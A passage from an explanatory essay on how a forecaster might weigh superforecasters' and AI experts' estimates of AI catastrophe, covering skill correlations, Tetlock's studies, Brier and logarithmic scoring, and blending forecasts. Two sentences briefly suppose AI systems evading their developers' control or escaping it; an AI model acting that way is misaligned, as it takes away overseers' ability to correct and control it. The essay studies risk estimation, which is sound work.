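|---|---|---|
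| 100% | 86% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 68% | 13.6% |
| 60% | 57% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10.1% |

A figure of 50% means the two skills are unrelated, so her estimate does not change. If she uses 75% and also lowers the factor from six to two, her estimate rises only to 11.7%.

The little evidence that exists suggests a fairly weak connection. In Tetlock's 1997 group, people's forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons had almost no correlation with their forecasts of nuclear war (−0.07 to 0.15 for wars over the next 10 to 100 years). A belief that nuclear deterrence is fragile strongly predicted fear of war, but had no correlation with forecasts of which countries would get the bomb. The group had only 34 people, so this isn't conclusive. But the case resembles AI in that one question is who will acquire a dangerous technology and the other is what will happen once they have it.

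The tournament provides more direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Even if accuracy carried over completely to risk, this would help Nadia little, because the most accurate forecasters gave much the same range of risks as the least accurate. But the institute measured accuracy across all subjects. Accuracy on AI questions alone might correlate with risk estimates, since the superforecasters did worse on those questions and also gave lower risks.

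Fast progress also makes the first of Carlsmith's six claims more likely, so it can raise the risk even if Nadia learns nothing from it about reasoning styles. She should not count the progress twice, as a reason both to expect dangerous AI sooner and to trust the people who predicted it.

The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 won't help her much either. The tournament's superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.99%, and its AI experts gave it 99.65%. The ratio is 1.003, so her odds will barely change. She would learn more about which risk estimate to trust from how AI systems behave when they have a chance to evade their developers' control.

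### The case for blending the styles

Neither style has a clearly better record on risk, so Nadia might keep some of both, and forecasting research gives her some support. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. In the 25-year study, averaging helped most on the questions with the longest time horizons, and the average was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. Tetlock and his colleagues suspect that people's 25-year forecasts differed largely because of random errors, which cancel out when the forecasts are averaged.

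The Brier score makes part of this benefit a matter of arithmetic. If two people give an event probabilities *f* and *g*, the score of their average forecast is better than the average of their two scores by exactly

(*f* − *g*)² / 4

whatever happens. Someone who can't tell which of the two is the better forecaster therefore does better, on average, by using the midpoint than by picking one at random. The gain grows with the disagreement.

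Blending can still do worse than the better of the two forecasts. The midpoint between the experts' and superforecasters' predictions for the price of hydrogen was $4.00, further from the truth than the superforecasters' figure. Both groups had erred in the same direction, so averaging could not cancel their errors. Averaging forecasts of AI risk would have the same problem if forecasters using both styles overlooked the same way things could go wrong, or the same reason they wouldn't.

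Nadia also has to choose how to blend the two estimates. Her 10% is their ordinary average, which makes sense if she believes one of them is about right but doesn't know which. If she thinks both are distorted estimates of one true risk, she might take the geometric mean of their odds, as the organizers of the adversarial collaboration did for Blake and Yael. This gives only 1.7%, or 10.4% with the weight of 6/7 she uses after the news of fast progress. Her choice of formula can therefore change her estimate as much as everything she has learned about AI since 2022.

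She could instead blend the styles within each part of the problem. To estimate how soon companies will adopt a new system, she can start from how long earlier technologies took and ask whether software that needs no new factories should spread faster. There is no comparable record of what such a system would do if it escaped control, so she will have to rely more on mechanisms there and give a wide range. This takes more work than averaging two numbers, but it uses each style where it has had some success.

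### The case against deferring to forecasters with good records

Nadia might prefer to skip all this and adopt the estimate of whoever has forecast best. This is attractive because a track record is public and doesn't depend on how persuasive the forecaster is. It is often sensible for questions that resolve within a year or two.

The case is much weaker for extinction by 2100. She would first have to decide which record to use, since superforecasters have the better general reputation but the experts did better on AI. Then she would have to assume that skill on ordinary questions extends to an event unlike any of them. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range numbers are closer to opinion polls than to forecasts. That seems too strong, since the participants spent months giving reasons for their numbers, but nobody has tested those numbers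 against outcomes.

Forecasters can also build an excellent record by giving low probabilities to disasters, as long as none occurs. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No war occurred, and the experts' average score on the war questions that had resolved by 2022 was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others (lower is better). Tetlock and his colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a war had broken out before 2007. The experts' score rose to 0.85 and the others' to 0.73, which made the experts the less accurate group. A rare disaster would cause the same reversal in any field where the people with the best records are also the least worried about it.

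Brier scores can hide large differences between forecasts of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores almost exactly 1, although the first estimate was 10,000 times as high. Logarithmic scoring, which uses the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them clearly, with scores of 4.6 and 13.8. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend it for extreme risks because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss those risks. But it too can distinguish between these forecasters only after the catastrophe has happened.

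None of this is a reason to defer to the worried side. Someone who predicted the rise in test scores has no record on extinction either. The respondents to the 2025 survey who did well on benchmarks were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from its models to "high" in 2025, which it did. They also expected far more public concern about technology than there was, so their errors on social effects and dangers went in both directions.

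More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will show who was accurate over eight years. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who do well over this longer period hold different views on existential risk.
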